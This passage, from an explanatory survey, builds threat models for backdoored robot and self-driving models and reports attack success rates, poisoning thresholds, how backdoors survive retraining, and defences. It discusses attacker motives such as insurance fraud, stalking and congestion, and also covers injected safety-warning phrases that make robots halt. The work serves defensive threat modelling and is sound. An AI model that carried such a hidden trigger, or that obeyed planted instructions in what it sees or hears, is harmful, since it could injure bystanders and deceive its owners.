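| 2 | Staying in lane on a motorway | Yes, within seconds | Yes, if regulators ground the fleet | No | At first |
| 3 | Turning off a hob | Yes, if nobody notices in time | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Handing over medicine | Depends on the medicine | No | No | Yes |
| 5 | Making way for an ambulance | Possibly the patient | A little | No | Yes |
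| 6 | Locking the front door | Rarely | No | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Collecting a passenger | Rarely | Yes, across a fleet | No | Yes |
| 8 | Parking | Rarely | A little | No | Yes |
| 9 | Vacuuming a flat | No | A little, for a paid service | No | Yes |
| 10 | Folding laundry | No | No | No | Yes |

Injury counts most in this ranking, then how much time other people have to step in, then money and access. Simply counting the yeses would work poorly, because locking the door would rank equal to turning off the hob. Yielding to a pedestrian comes first because the pedestrian has no protection from the impact and probably no warning. A car that drifts out of its lane at motorway speed could kill more people, but other drivers may be able to avoid it.

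The hob is lower in the table because a fire takes time to develop, and a smoke alarm or a person in the next room may prevent it. Medicine could belong almost anywhere, because missing a vitamin tablet does no harm but missing a dose of insulin can put someone in hospital. A threat model should therefore specify whose medicine it is and whether anyone else checks that they take it. A car's failure to make way for an ambulance is harmful only if one happens to be behind it at the time.

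A particular attacker might rank the tasks quite differently. A burglar would put locking the front door first, and an extortionist would be more interested in picking up passengers. A failure to fold laundry would easily pass for an ordinary fault, but no attacker would gain much from it.

A robot can still be dangerous when its task ranks low. *State Backdoor* (2026) warns that a compromised arm could knock over nearby objects, press too hard on fragile ones or move unpredictably towards people. A robot folding towels could injure a toddler by swinging its arm. The tests cover what happens if the task isn't done, so a threat model must also cover what the robot does instead.

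### Any failure will do

Li and colleagues divide the behaviour of a triggered VLA into untargeted deviation, targeted hijacking and drift that builds over time. A slightly different division is more useful for matching attacks to motives. The machine may fail in any way, fail in a way the attacker chose, competently pursue a different goal, or stop.

*BadVLA* is the standard experiment on untargeted failure. The researchers compromised versions of OpenVLA and tested them on four sets of LIBERO tasks with three triggers: a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. They calculated the attack success rate as

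$$\text{ASR} = \min\left(1,\ \left(1-\frac{T_{b}}{T_{c}}\right)\cdot\frac{N_{b}}{N_{c}}\right),$$

where $T$ is the task success rate with the trigger and $N$ the rate without it, for the backdoored model ($b$) and a clean one ($c$). The first factor gives the share of successes that the attack destroyed. The second lowers the score if the backdoored model has become worse at its ordinary work.

On the set of long tasks, for example, the clean model succeeded 96.7% of the time with or without the block of pixels. The backdoored model succeeded 95.0% of the time without it and never with it, so the attack scored 1 × 95.0 / 96.7, or 98.2%. This score doesn't distinguish between an arm that misses the soup tin by a centimetre and one that throws it across the room.

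Averaged over the four sets, the attack scored between 96.1% and 98.3%, depending on the trigger. In ten of the twelve combinations of trigger and task set, the robot did not complete any triggered tasks. *AttackVLA* later repeated the attack on OpenVLA and two other models and found average failure rates of at least 98%. The attack still scored between 91% and 98% on average after further training on other tasks. A company that buys a compromised model therefore can't assume that adapting it to its own robot will remove the backdoor.

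In the recorded movements, the arm starts normally, gradually leaves its intended path and then misses the object. In a household robot, this could easily pass for clumsiness. All of these results come from simulation. The attack in *BadVLA* is untargeted, as the paper's conclusion says, because nobody chose where the arm would go, although the introduction describes the attack design as "targeted".

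Untargeted failure is useful to an insider, and to a competitor who can cause enough of it. It is not much use against one particular person unless the failed task is near the top of the table, such as turning off a hob.

### A chosen manner of failing

An attacker who needs a convincing accident wants more control over how the robot fails. In *TrapVLA*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm four hidden failures, each triggered by different wording in the instruction. The gripper could close before it reached the object, close beside it, open before reaching the destination, or put the object down in the wrong place, all of which are mistakes robots also make without an attack.

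The scoring is much stricter than in *BadVLA*. The researchers recorded the gripper's position when it first closed or opened, measured its displacement $\mathbf{d}$ from the correct position, and compared this with the offset $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ that the attacker wanted. A trial counted as a success only if

$$\lVert \mathbf{d}-\boldsymbol{\Delta}\rVert_1 < 0.03,$$

which means that the errors along the three axes had to add up to less than 0.03 (presumably metres, or 3 cm). A robot that failed in some other way did not count.

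With OpenVLA-OFT as the victim, the attacks succeeded in 87.2% to 99.4% of simulated trials, depending on the failure and the task set. Without a trigger, the attacked models completed 92.4% to 98.8% of tasks, close to the rate for clean models. Performance fell more in a second model, π0.5, which completed 87.2% of the long tasks without a trigger, compared with 96.0% for its clean counterpart. A buyer who could test both versions might notice that difference, but few buyers have a clean version to test.

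Liu and colleagues also tried the attack on a real arm that had to pick up and place an aubergine or a cup, with 30 trials per condition. The arm failed in the chosen way in 93.3% to 100% of triggered trials. Without a trigger, it completed 93.3% of the aubergine tasks and all of the cup tasks. DropVLA, an earlier attack tested for comparison, produced the chosen failure in at most 43.3% of trials on the same arm. An attacker can therefore control a failure precisely outside simulation, at least on one arm doing two simple tasks.

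A robot arm that lets go too early hurts nobody if it is holding an aubergine, but it could scald someone if it is handing them a mug of boiling water. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, gives the example of a robot that suddenly drops a knife. Someone who wants to hurt one person can use this kind of failure because it looks like an accident, and a fraudster could use it to break something insured. The main weakness for both attackers is that the victim still has to be in the right place.

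### A different goal

A machine can also abandon its owner's task and carry out the attacker's instead. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of this kind, called GoBA. In the main experiment, a simulated arm did ordinary LIBERO tasks, such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. The trigger was a box with a toxic-material label, and seeing it was meant to make the arm abandon its task, pick up the box and put it on the right-hand side of the table.

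The researchers sorted the results into three levels. At the lowest, the robot touched nothing. In the middle, it tried to pick up the box but dropped it, missed its grip or put it in the wrong place. At the highest, it completed the attacker's task. The model π0 reached the highest level in 97.0% of triggered trials on average, and OpenVLA in 58.4%. On average, the attack did not reduce either model's performance when the trigger was absent.

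The results for OpenVLA show how much the definition of success matters. These are all scores for the same attack:

| What counts as a successful attack | Score |
|---|---|
| *BadVLA*'s formula | 99.6% |
| The robot fails its ordinary task | 98.9% |
| The robot at least touches the box | about 96% |
| The robot puts the box where the attacker wanted it | 58.4% |

An insider who only wants the robot to fail has a 98.9% success rate, compared with 58.4% for someone who needs the box in a particular place.

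The gap widened when Zhou, Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a knife, which was hard for the robot to grasp. The robot tried and failed to carry out the attacker's task in 59.0% of trials and succeeded in 25.6%. A backdoor meant to make the arm pick up the right object but take it to the wrong place did not work. This is mildly reassuring about medicine, since bringing the right pills to the wrong person would require much the same behaviour. But the result comes from one simulated set of tasks and could easily change with a different model.

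The targeted method in *AttackVLA*, called BackdoorVLA, is similar but makes the robot reproduce a longer sequence of actions. It succeeded in 58.4% of triggered trials across three models and four sets of simulated tasks, coincidentally the same figure as GoBA's. The success rate averaged about 75% for OpenVLA, 52% for SpatialVLA and 48% for π0-fast. On the set of long and varied tasks, the average across the three models fell to 28%.

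The researchers also tested BackdoorVLA on a real arm. The arm's ordinary job was to put a blue cup on a plate, and the attacker wanted it to pick up a piece of fried chicken and put it in the bin or on the plate. The arm did what the attacker wanted half the time. But it also failed four out of ten ordinary jobs without the backdoor triggered, so a household might well return such a robot before anyone used the backdoor.

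An attacker who wants a robot to achieve a different goal depends on its skill, because an arm that often drops things will drop them for the attacker too. This may help explain why GoBA worked better on π0, which completed about 94% of its ordinary tasks before the attack, than on OpenVLA, which completed about 77%. The two models also generate movements differently, which Zhou, Xiao and colleagues point to as an explanation. If skill does matter, better household robots will be more useful to this kind of attacker, even if untargeted attacks have little room left to improve.

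A burglar who wants a robot to unlock a door has to change its goal, not just make it fail at its current task. The same is true of anyone who wants the robot to do something outside that task, such as turning on a hob in an empty kitchen. *BEAT* describes a similar attack on agents that plan from camera images, in which a visible object makes the agent switch to the attacker's multi-step plan. A terrorist could also use this kind of backdoor, particularly in a car, although making a car drive competently towards a crowd is a far bigger step from these experiments than making a robot move a box.

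Making a robot complete a recognisable task can expose the attack. If a robot unlocks the front door when its owner asked for soup, the owner is unlikely to mistake this for clumsiness. Software detectors provide some evidence of how easily defenders can catch each kind of attack. The detector in *TMT* learned from runs without a trigger on three LIBERO tasks, then monitored the robot on tasks that were not in its training data. It caught 100% of triggered runs with *BadVLA*, 83.43% with GoBA and 73.6% with DropVLA, which makes the gripper open. Its false alarm rates on clean runs were 0.57%, 8.57% and 0% respectively.

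The order suggests, but doesn't prove, that general disruption is easiest to detect and a single well-timed slip is hardest. The attacks used different triggers, and the detector examines signals inside the model instead of the arm's movements. A homeowner sees only the movements and might spot GoBA sooner than BadVLA.

### Stopping

An extortionist or a protester may want the machine to do nothing at all. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) is the most relevant study of this in a home. A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable, and here the robot stops because it hears a short phrase that sounds like a safety warning. The phrase is an instruction planted in the robot's surroundings, not a backdoor, and it works because a robot ought to stop when somebody shouts a warning.

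Steinberg and Gal simulated a home robot that received pictures of a room, a transcript of its microphone audio and a task. They tested four models from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and the OpenGVLab group, with seven versions of the robot's standing instructions. The models chose from 25 actions, but no physical robot took part, so the results show only whether the models decided to stop.

With the basic instructions and the five most effective phrases, the models halted in 45% to 84% of trials. With a wider range of phrases, they halted in 9.6% to 40.4%. In four-turn conversations, they halted in 24.2% to 87.0%, depending on the model. The paper's introduction attributes a peak of 98.3% to conversations, but in the detailed results that figure comes from a separate test in which one model was given three different phrases.

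The defences involved a trade-off between resisting false warnings and responding to real ones. Instructing the models to treat everything in the audio as unreliable cut the average halt rate for the five phrases from 67.6% to 11.7%, but each model then responded to fewer than 7% of warnings about real hazards. Qwen3-VL mostly stopped halting but still paused to acknowledge the warning in 88% of trials, so the task still didn't get done. All seven versions of the defence were changes to written instructions. Steinberg and Gal recommend protection outside the language model, such as checking who is speaking or adding a separate safety system, but they didn't test it.

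Attackers can also freeze a VLA by altering its camera images. In *AttackVLA*'s tests, *FreezeVLA*'s altered images kept OpenVLA motionless in about 95% of trials and π0-fast in about 60%. These images work on unmodified models, but a backdoor can have the same effect. TabVLA, a backdoor that forces the gripper open, left the robot in what the benchmark counts as a static state in about 88% to 95% of simulated trials, depending on the trigger, but in only 20% of trials on a real arm.

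Making machines stop is useful to an extortionist if it affects enough of them, and to a protester if it happens somewhere visible. A competitor could benefit too, because a fleet that keeps blocking streets gets bad publicity even if nobody is hurt. A shouted warning may be enough to stop a single machine, though.

### When stopping is safe

Engineers often treat stopping as the safe response to a fault. This is sensible when the machine's own movement is the only danger, as with a robot arm folding laundry. But if another danger is already growing, such as a pan overheating on the hob, stopping may leave somebody in more danger than carrying on.

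On the road, whether a stopped car is a nuisance or a danger depends mainly on where it stops and how fast other people are driving. Suppose a robotaxi stops in its lane just past a bend, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly on a dry road. At 30 km/h, that driver needs about 17 metres to stop, so a taxi stuck on a residential street is usually only a nuisance. At 100 km/h, the distance is about 97 metres. If the taxi comes into view 60 metres ahead, the driver can't stop in time and will hit it unless they swerve.

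One of Steinberg and Gal's simulated household tasks is to take a walker, a frame that helps people keep their balance, to a Mrs Patel. If the robot stops while vacuuming her hallway, the floor stays dusty, but if it stops halfway across the room with her walker, she may get up to fetch it herself and fall. The robot would not have touched her, and its log would record only an unfinished delivery.

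## What access the attacker is assumed to have

Using a backdoor to stop a robot while it carries Mrs Patel's walker across the room takes two steps, possibly years apart. The first is planting, in which someone puts the behaviour into the model. The second is activation, in which the trigger appears where the machine can see or hear it. Most experiments assume that one attacker can do both, but many people who could do one could not do the other.

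### Who can plant and who can activate

*Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) examines what access each kind of attack requires and concludes that an adversary who can't modify the training data has no backdoor to exploit. For robots this is slightly too narrow, because an attacker who runs the training can use their own data. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) assumes the attacker may control the data, the training process or both, and gives two typical cases. In one, a developer downloads a poisoned dataset that the attacker has published. In the other, a developer who has clean data but too few computers hires a contractor to do the training, and the contractor returns a compromised model.

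| Person | Could they plant a backdoor? | Could they activate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of training data | Yes, if the developer uses their recordings | Not from that position |
| Publisher of a fine-tuned model | Yes, if the developer adopts the model | Not from that position |
| Contractor who trains the model | Yes | Not from that position |
| Insider at the manufacturer | Yes, with access to data or training | Sometimes, for example through remote commands |
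| Someone who controls updates | Yes, by replacing the model | Sometimes, if the same channel carries instructions |
| Passer-by | No | Yes, if the trigger is an object or a spoken word |

Only the insider and the person who controls updates could plausibly both alter the model and present the trigger without help. A spouse or carer who wants to hurt one person can easily leave an object on the kitchen table, but has almost no chance of altering the robot's model. A data supplier could alter the model but would struggle to place an object in a particular home. Each would need a partner, unless the supplier chose a trigger that turns up in ordinary life and gave up control over who gets hurt and when.

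Some triggers also require more than one kind of access. BackdoorVLA, the targeted attack in *AttackVLA*, needs a particular object in view and a particular phrase in the instruction, so the attacker has to influence both the room and what the owner says. One trigger in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) combines the arm's starting pose with a small change to the position data the model receives, which a passer-by could hardly arrange. A high attack success rate for such a trigger applies only to attackers who can supply every part of it.

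### What the attacker knows

Researchers usually describe an attacker by how much the attacker knows about the system. Huang and colleagues define three levels of knowledge for attacks on robots that a language model controls. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's parameters and the robot's full programming interface. A grey-box attacker might know which language model plans the tasks and how it receives requests, but not how the motor controllers or hardware safety filters work. A black-box attacker has no inside knowledge and can only speak or type to the robot as a user would.

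Huang and colleagues consider white-box attacks the most powerful but the least practical, because they typically require a malicious insider or a complete leak. Black-box attacks are more practical but often weaker, since the attacker relies on trial and error. This ranking makes more sense for a robotaxi whose software is secret than for a robot built on OpenVLA. Anyone can download OpenVLA's parameters, so an outsider could know most of what an insider knows about that model.

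Knowing a model is also different from being able to change it. Studying OpenVLA doesn't let the student alter the copy in anyone's kitchen, but a data supplier might alter that copy without ever seeing its parameters. *SoK* (2025), a review of defences against backdoors, includes an attacker like the supplier, who can add malicious samples to part of the training data but has no control over the model or the training. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), which studies software agents, similarly assumes a grey-box attacker who knows what the agent observes and which actions it can take, but doesn't need the parameters.

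None of these access levels indicates an attacker's motive. Sammy Azdoufal, who reached thousands of strangers' vacuums, only wanted to steer his own. A stalker may want to misuse a robot but know nothing about it except which home it is in. In a paper, the term "white-box" describes what the researchers had on their computers, so anyone writing a threat model still needs separate evidence that someone with that knowledge would want to use it.

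### Three routes to the same planner

In *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared a set of attacks, named BALD, that need different kinds of access when activated. They tested the attacks on GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Newer models have since replaced these, so the comparison between attack routes is more useful than the percentages, which are weak evidence about current planners.

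Each model worked as a task planner that read a written description of a situation and chose what to do. The attacker wanted the car to make a wrong lane change in a motorway simulator, and to accelerate into an obstacle in scenes based on nuScenes, a collection of real driving recordings. In a simulated home, the attacker wanted the robot to put a knife on the bed. In all three settings, the attacker fine-tuned a model, published it and waited for someone to adopt it.

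The routes differ in how the trigger reaches the planner. In the word route, the attacker breaks into the running system and adds a trigger word to the text the planner reads. In the scenario route, the attacker changes the surroundings, such as by leaving a bin at the roadside. The database route exploits planners that look up notes about similar situations before deciding. The attacker adds an entry containing a trigger word to the database, and the planner reads it when a matching situation arises.

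| Route | Access needed for activation | Motorway simulator | nuScenes scenes | Simulated home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | A break-in to the running system | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scenario | The ability to change the surroundings | 74.2% to 100% | 36% to 86% | 85% |
| Database | The ability to add entries to the database | 95.2% to 100% | 35.5% | 100% |

The ranges cover the three models, except in the home, where only GPT-3.5 took part.

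The word route has the best results, but the access it requires is the hardest to get. A backdoor also adds the least here, because someone who can rewrite the planner's input could probably cause trouble by writing a harmful request directly. The backdoor mostly helps this attacker hide the attack, since one odd word in a log looks less suspicious than an order to hit something.

The scenario route needs no break-in, so it is the more worrying one for a car on a public street. The abstract gives this route success rates "exceeding 65%" and up to 90%, but the detailed results range from 36% (PaLM 2 on nuScenes) to 100% (the same model in the motorway simulator). The average of the six driving results is 78.2%.

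Jiao and colleagues also tested the scenario models on scenes that resembled the trigger scene without matching it, and the hidden behaviour appeared in 2% to 42% of them. Both extremes came from PaLM 2. Its rate was 42% in the simulator, where the attack always worked, and 2% on nuScenes, where the attack worked only 36% of the time. These rates would overstate how often a car misbehaves in ordinary traffic, because the test scenes were deliberately similar to the trigger. But a fleet meets many similar scenes, and each one gives the company a chance to notice the hidden behaviour.

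A careful buyer might notice the scenario backdoor sooner, because it made the model worse at ordinary driving. GPT-3.5 with this backdoor chose correctly in 78% of ordinary motorway tests, compared with 100% for a version fine-tuned without a backdoor. The backdoor triggered by a word lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

In the nuScenes test of the database route, the database held three planted entries among 25 honest ones, and the system retrieved a planted entry for only 35.5% of the test scenes (11 of 31). Whenever it did, the planner behaved as the attacker wanted, so the lookup was the attack's weak point. All three models have the same score because the lookup happens before the model is involved. Jiao and colleagues list this route as needing no intrusion into the system, but somebody still has to write to the database, and a company that lets only a few employees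 do this has largely closed the route to outsiders. Checking the entries for errors would not help much, because the planted ones were factually correct.

In the simulated home, the scenario trigger was any task in the kitchen, and six of the ten standard test tasks involved work there. An owner who asked the robot to wash the dishes would have activated the backdoor with no one else present. The attacker would not have needed access to the home, but could not have chosen in which home or on which day the backdoor was activated.

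The tests were small. Most of the nuScenes figures come from about 50 scenes, so one scene moves a score by about two percentage points. GPT-4 also wrote the nuScenes answers that were counted as correct. Human annotators checked ten of these, and their majority vote agreed with about 90%.

### When the model writes the robot's code

Some planners give the robot a short program to run instead of a list of actions. In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) showed how to attack the model that writes this program. The model learns the task from a few worked examples in its prompt, and the attacker poisons some of them. The model then writes a program that looks normal but calls a function the attacker has installed on the robot, and that function does something harmful when the camera sees a certain object.

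Strictly, this isn't a backdoor as defined at the start, because the attack involves no training and never changes the model's parameters. Replacing the poisoned examples would end the attack, at least for programs written afterwards. But it has the same two moments as a backdoor, and its list of access requirements is unusually long. The attacker must get the poisoned examples in front of the model and install a function on the machine, perhaps through a routine update. The user must then include an ordinary trigger word in the request while the object is in view.

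With all this in place, the attack worked in 82.5% of tests on a simulated household planner. In one test, someone asked for a banana and the robot threw a phone in the bin. The planner also wrote faulty programs for 7.5% of requests that contained no trigger word.

The researchers then tried a real vehicle with a test version of a commercial self-driving system on a closed road. They set it to drive slowly and stop behind cardboard boxes. It hit the boxes in eight of ten runs with the object in view and in none of the ten runs without it. In the two runs with the object but no collision, the camera hadn't recognised the object because of its distance and angle. In three of the eight collisions, the car gave a warning and braked during the last half second, which was too late.

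Liu, Zhou and colleagues describe their attacker as having black-box knowledge, meaning no access to information about the model. That is accurate but could mislead, because the attacker also has software running on the car. Anyone who can install a function on a car can make it crash without a language model. The reason to use one is again disguise. Five experienced programmers read 20 programs generated for an image-analysis task and flagged none of them. When they could also read the hidden function, they caught 65%, at an average of 15.4 minutes each. Reviewing a planner's code is therefore of little use unless the reviewers can also see everything it calls.

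The hidden function is ordinary software, so an attacker can also use it to spy, which a backdoor in a model doesn't allow by itself. On a small laboratory vehicle, one version sent camera pictures to the attacker when a face appeared, succeeding in 90% of tests.

Poisoned examples may be less effective against a planner that has been fine-tuned for its task. Jiao and colleagues tested an earlier attack, BadChain, that tampers only with the examples in the prompt. Against models fine-tuned for driving, it succeeded in 5.6% to 48.4% of tests. The two attacks differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but fine-tuning seems to give some protection against an attacker who can alter only the prompt.

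### How much data an attacker has to alter

For an attacker who supplies training data, the main question is how much of it they need to control. Researchers state this as the poisoning rate,

$$\rho = \frac{N_p}{N_c + N_p},$$

where $N_p$ is the number of poisoned demonstrations and $N_c$ the number of clean ones. The rates in published attacks vary widely. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* assumes 20% by default, *State Backdoor* treats 10% as the best compromise, and BALD's word route reached nearly 100% success with 7.5%. An outsider would struggle to supply a fifth of a large company's recordings without anyone asking who they were.

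In 2026, *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* lowered the poisoning rate to 1% for an attack that gives the robot a different goal. On one set of simulated tasks, a robot running OpenVLA-OFT completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of triggered trials and its ordinary task in 95.2% of clean ones. The attack's average success rate across four models and four task sets was 78.2%. On a real arm, with two poisoned demonstrations for every 200 clean ones, it succeeded in 46 of 80 trials.

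These figures assume an attacker who has white-box knowledge and also runs the training. When the researchers kept their specially designed trigger but trained the model on the mixed data in a more ordinary way, the success rate on the same task set fell from 86.4% to 68.8%. With an ordinary object as the trigger, it was 20.4% even with the special training. Two earlier attacks succeeded 7.6% and 14.8% of the time at the same poisoning rate. A 1% poisoning rate can therefore be enough for a contractor who trains the model. For someone who only sends in recordings, the closest figure is 68.8%, but that attack still required access to the model's parameters to design the trigger.

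Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, tested an attacker who can only contribute training data. They trained smolVLA, a small open-source VLA, to move a Lego brick with a cheap real arm, using 320 clean recordings. After they added three poisoned recordings, the arm completed none of its tasks when the instruction contained the trigger word. Instead, it moved to a fixed position and stayed there. Without the trigger word, it succeeded about half the time, the same as a clean model.

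With one poisoned recording, the model succeeded 6.7% of the time when the trigger word was present, compared with 27.8% for the clean model. The clean model succeeded 50% of the time without the word, so the unfamiliar word alone explains part of the drop from 50% to 6.7%. The result with three poisoned recordings is more convincing, because a clean model would be unlikely to freeze in that exact position. Both results come from one robot arm, one task and one trigger word.

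It isn't clear how the number of poisoned recordings an attacker needs depends on the size of the dataset. Bühler and Schutera point to a community collection on LeRobot, an open-source robotics platform, which held about 22,900 recordings. If an attacker needs a fixed share of about 1%, that means roughly 230 poisoned recordings. But the number needed may stay nearly the same as datasets grow. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found this for language models, and Bühler and Schutera quote its figure of 250 samples for models of very different sizes. If robots behaved the same way and three recordings were still enough, the attacker would need to alter only 0.013% of the LeRobot collection. Nobody has tested either figure on a robot dataset of that size, so anyone writing a threat model should state which assumption they make.

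### Must the victim adopt the attacker's model?

BALD depends on someone choosing to download a stranger's model. A developer could have reason to do so, because the backdoored model performs well. GPT-3.5 without special training made the right decision in 68.8% of the motorway tests, while the version with the word backdoor did so in 99.2%, so a developer comparing the two would pick the compromised one. Liu, Zhou and colleagues add that the model could be offered on a website that closely resembles the original publisher's, so the developer may believe they are downloading the original. The compromised part can also be smaller than a whole model. MuTRAP, an attack described in the section on household robots, uses a small task-specific add-on.

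An attacker who contributes to a shared dataset only needs a developer to train on the data, not to adopt the attacker's model. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) considers poisoned data that also raises a model's score on a public test. Developers who select training data by its effect on that score would choose the poisoned data. Platforms also use community recordings to train base models for general release, so a backdoor could reach people who have never heard of the dataset.

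*Malice in Agentland* includes a more indirect route, in which the attacker alters the environment where the developer collects data, without touching the data itself. The study concerns software agents, and nobody seems to have tried this with a household robot. But companies such as Tau Robotics gather training data in customers' homes, where they have little control over what the cameras see.

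How much of this applies depends on who builds the machine. If a robotaxi company trains its own model from scratch on recordings from its own cars, an attacker would probably need an insider, a contractor or control of the updates. A start-up that fine-tunes an open model on community recordings is exposed to nearly every route in this section. A threat model that assumes the manufacturer downloads its model should therefore justify that assumption.

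### Does later training remove the backdoor?

Developers usually train a downloaded model further on their own recordings, which may weaken or erase a backdoor they don't know about. The experiments have produced conflicting results on how well this works.

| Attack | Success after further training on clean data | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA*, repeated by Zhou, Wei and colleagues | 31.7% | The robot fails its task |
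| BALD, word route | 58%, down from 100% | The planner makes the chosen decision |
| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* | 73.4%, down from 86.4% | The robot completes the attacker's task |
| INFUSE, by Zhou, Wei and colleagues | 95.3% | The robot fails its task |

The figure for *BadVLA* is far below the 91% to 98% in the original paper. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that the original attack relied on the attacker being able to influence the user's own training. They planted the backdoor in the base model and then trained it further on clean data, as an unsuspecting customer would, and about two thirds of the effect disappeared. The risk to buyers is therefore lower than the original result suggested, but a robot that fails nearly a third of the time when triggered is still unsafe.

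INFUSE is the same researchers' attempt at a backdoor that survives the customer's retraining. Their attacker controls the base model until its release and afterwards can't change it or see the customer's data. After retraining on clean data, the attack still succeeded 95.3% of the time on OpenVLA, 85.9% on π0.5 and 91.7% on SpatialVLA, all in simulation. Without the trigger, the backdoored OpenVLA scored 95.0% on its normal tasks, compared with 96.4% for an ordinary model.

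On a real arm, INFUSE scored 79.8%, which is the share of the arm's successes that disappeared when the trigger was present. The arm succeeded in only 28.3% of attempts at its three tasks without the trigger and about 5% with it, so an owner might not notice the difference. The simulated results are stronger evidence that a backdoor can survive retraining, though they too count only untargeted failures.

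*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* covers the targeted case. The attack's success rate fell from 86.4% to 77.4% after 1,000 steps of clean training and to 73.4% after 5,000. The robot's ordinary success rate had also dropped by step 5,000, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so part of the attack's decline probably came from the arm getting worse at its tasks rather than from the backdoor fading.

Training works much better when the defender knows the trigger. Jiao and colleagues retrained a planner on examples that paired the trigger word with the right decision, and attack success dropped from 100% to zero. Few defenders will know the trigger before an accident. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* also warns that a model can stop responding to the known trigger while other triggers still activate the backdoor. A company that retrains its cars after a crash would therefore need to test them on other possible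 triggers besides the object that caused it.

### Checks at the point of entry

Later training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, so it makes sense to stop one from getting in. Bühler and Schutera call for open-source robotics to take provenance seriously by keeping a record of who made each recording, when, and what anyone changed afterwards. Such records discourage anonymous contributors and let a developer remove everything from one source if it turns out to be malicious. They don't show that a recording was made honestly, and a contributor with a good reputation can be bribed or have their account stolen.

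Developers can also inspect the recordings, but whether this works depends on how many are poisoned, which is still unknown. Suppose an auditor spends 75 minutes watching 300 randomly chosen recordings, at 15 seconds each, from a collection of about 22,900, and recognises every poisoned one they watch. If the collection contains 230 poisoned recordings, the auditor has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If it contains three, the chance is about 4%. Automatic screening could cover the whole collection, but Bühler and Schutera leave open how few poisoned recordings an auditor could still detect.

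For a downloaded model, the equivalent check is a digital signature. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, and the developer uses a matching public key to confirm that nobody has altered it. This protects against a copy from a lookalike website but not against the original publisher, which is the attacker in both BALD and INFUSE. Examining the parameters isn't reliable either. Zhou, Wei and colleagues simulated an audit that reset up to a fifth of the model's modules, and INFUSE still scored 90.4%.

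Signed updates apply the same idea to machines already in use. A car or robot that rejects unsigned software is much harder to compromise through a device flaw or a break-in at the company's server, as long as the company stores its signing key elsewhere. But the signature only verifies where an update came from, not what the model in it has learned. If a manufacturer has unknowingly trained on poisoned recordings, it will sign the backdoor and deliver it to every customer. An insider with access to the training data could therefore plant a backdoor without the key.

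After a suspected compromise, the manufacturer can retrain from an earlier copy of the model that it trusts. This is more likely to remove the backdoor than further training the compromised version, but only if the poisoned recordings are no longer in the data. The manufacturer also needs clean samples that were not used in training, which *SoK* assumes defenders have. A large car company can probably collect these itself, but a small robot maker that depends on community data may not have them. An old copy may not help against an attack such as INFUSE, which inserts the backdoor before the model's release, so even the first version the manufacturer downloaded contains it.

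## How a hidden trigger could make a car dangerous

An attacker gains from a backdoor that survives all these checks only if it hurts someone or causes them a loss. Five studies cover parts of the chain from a car's sensors to an injury or loss, but none used a full-sized car. Three ran in simulators, and one of those three studies also used small laboratory robots. The other two only asked models questions about images. The closest to a road test is still the experiment by Liu, Zhou and colleagues in which a test vehicle ran into cardboard boxes. BALD's wrong lane changes and collisions also happened only on a computer.

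None of the five attacked an end-to-end driving model, so their success rates may not apply to one.

### A crash for the insurance money

In many countries, the driver behind is always at fault in a rear-end collision, for not keeping a safe distance. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) built an attack that exploits this rule. A fraudster drives the car in front and wants an automated car to hit it.

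The automated car in the study was meant to smooth out traffic. On a crowded road, small differences in speed can grow into stop-and-go waves even when nothing blocks the way, and one smoothly driven car can calm them. Wang and colleagues simulated this with 21 vehicles on a circular track 230 metres long. The car's controller learned by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and coming to prefer those that earned the most reward. It was rewarded for keeping the traffic fast and steady.

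In the insurance attack, the fraudster slows down in front of the automated car. The automated car measures the shrinking gap correctly, but the backdoor makes it accelerate when a clean controller would brake. In one run, the automated car was travelling at about 14 km/h behind a car doing 8 km/h, and hit it a second later. The difference in speed at impact works out at roughly 9 km/h, which could damage a bumper and support a claim for a sore neck. The automated car's insurer then pays the fraudster. Wang and colleagues ran the attack from 20 different starting arrangements, and the automated car crashed in all of them.

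This is close to the minor, accidental-looking crash that a fraudster needs. Ordinary testing would do little to reveal the backdoor, because without the trigger the backdoored controller earned an average reward of 468.2, close to the clean controller's 469.2. Two standard methods for finding poisoned training samples also failed.

The attack would make financial sense only for a group that repeated it against many cars running the same software, because a fraudster can already brake hard in front of a human driver without paying anyone to tamper with a model. A series of similar claims might well attract attention, and an automated car's cameras would probably record the car it hit. The Swiss Re Institute, the research arm of a reinsurance company, helped to fund the study, which suggests some interest from the insurance industry but isn't evidence that anyone has tried the attack.

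*Stop-and-Go* also describes a congestion attack, meant to cause a traffic jam. When the car in front slows slightly, the backdoored controller brakes at 2.1 m/s², although a clean one would have sped up a little. Five seconds later it accelerates again. The drivers behind react late and brake harder than necessary, and about 25 seconds after the first braking the stop-and-go waves return, with some cars at a standstill. A protester or an extortionist might gain from delaying drivers this way. The waves move away from the car that started them, so the police would struggle to find the cause.

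This attack is probably weaker than it looks on a circular track, where the wave keeps returning to the same cars. On an open road, an attacker would presumably need many compromised cars at once, and bulk taxi orders like those in Moscow would be far simpler.

### When other cars' movements are the trigger

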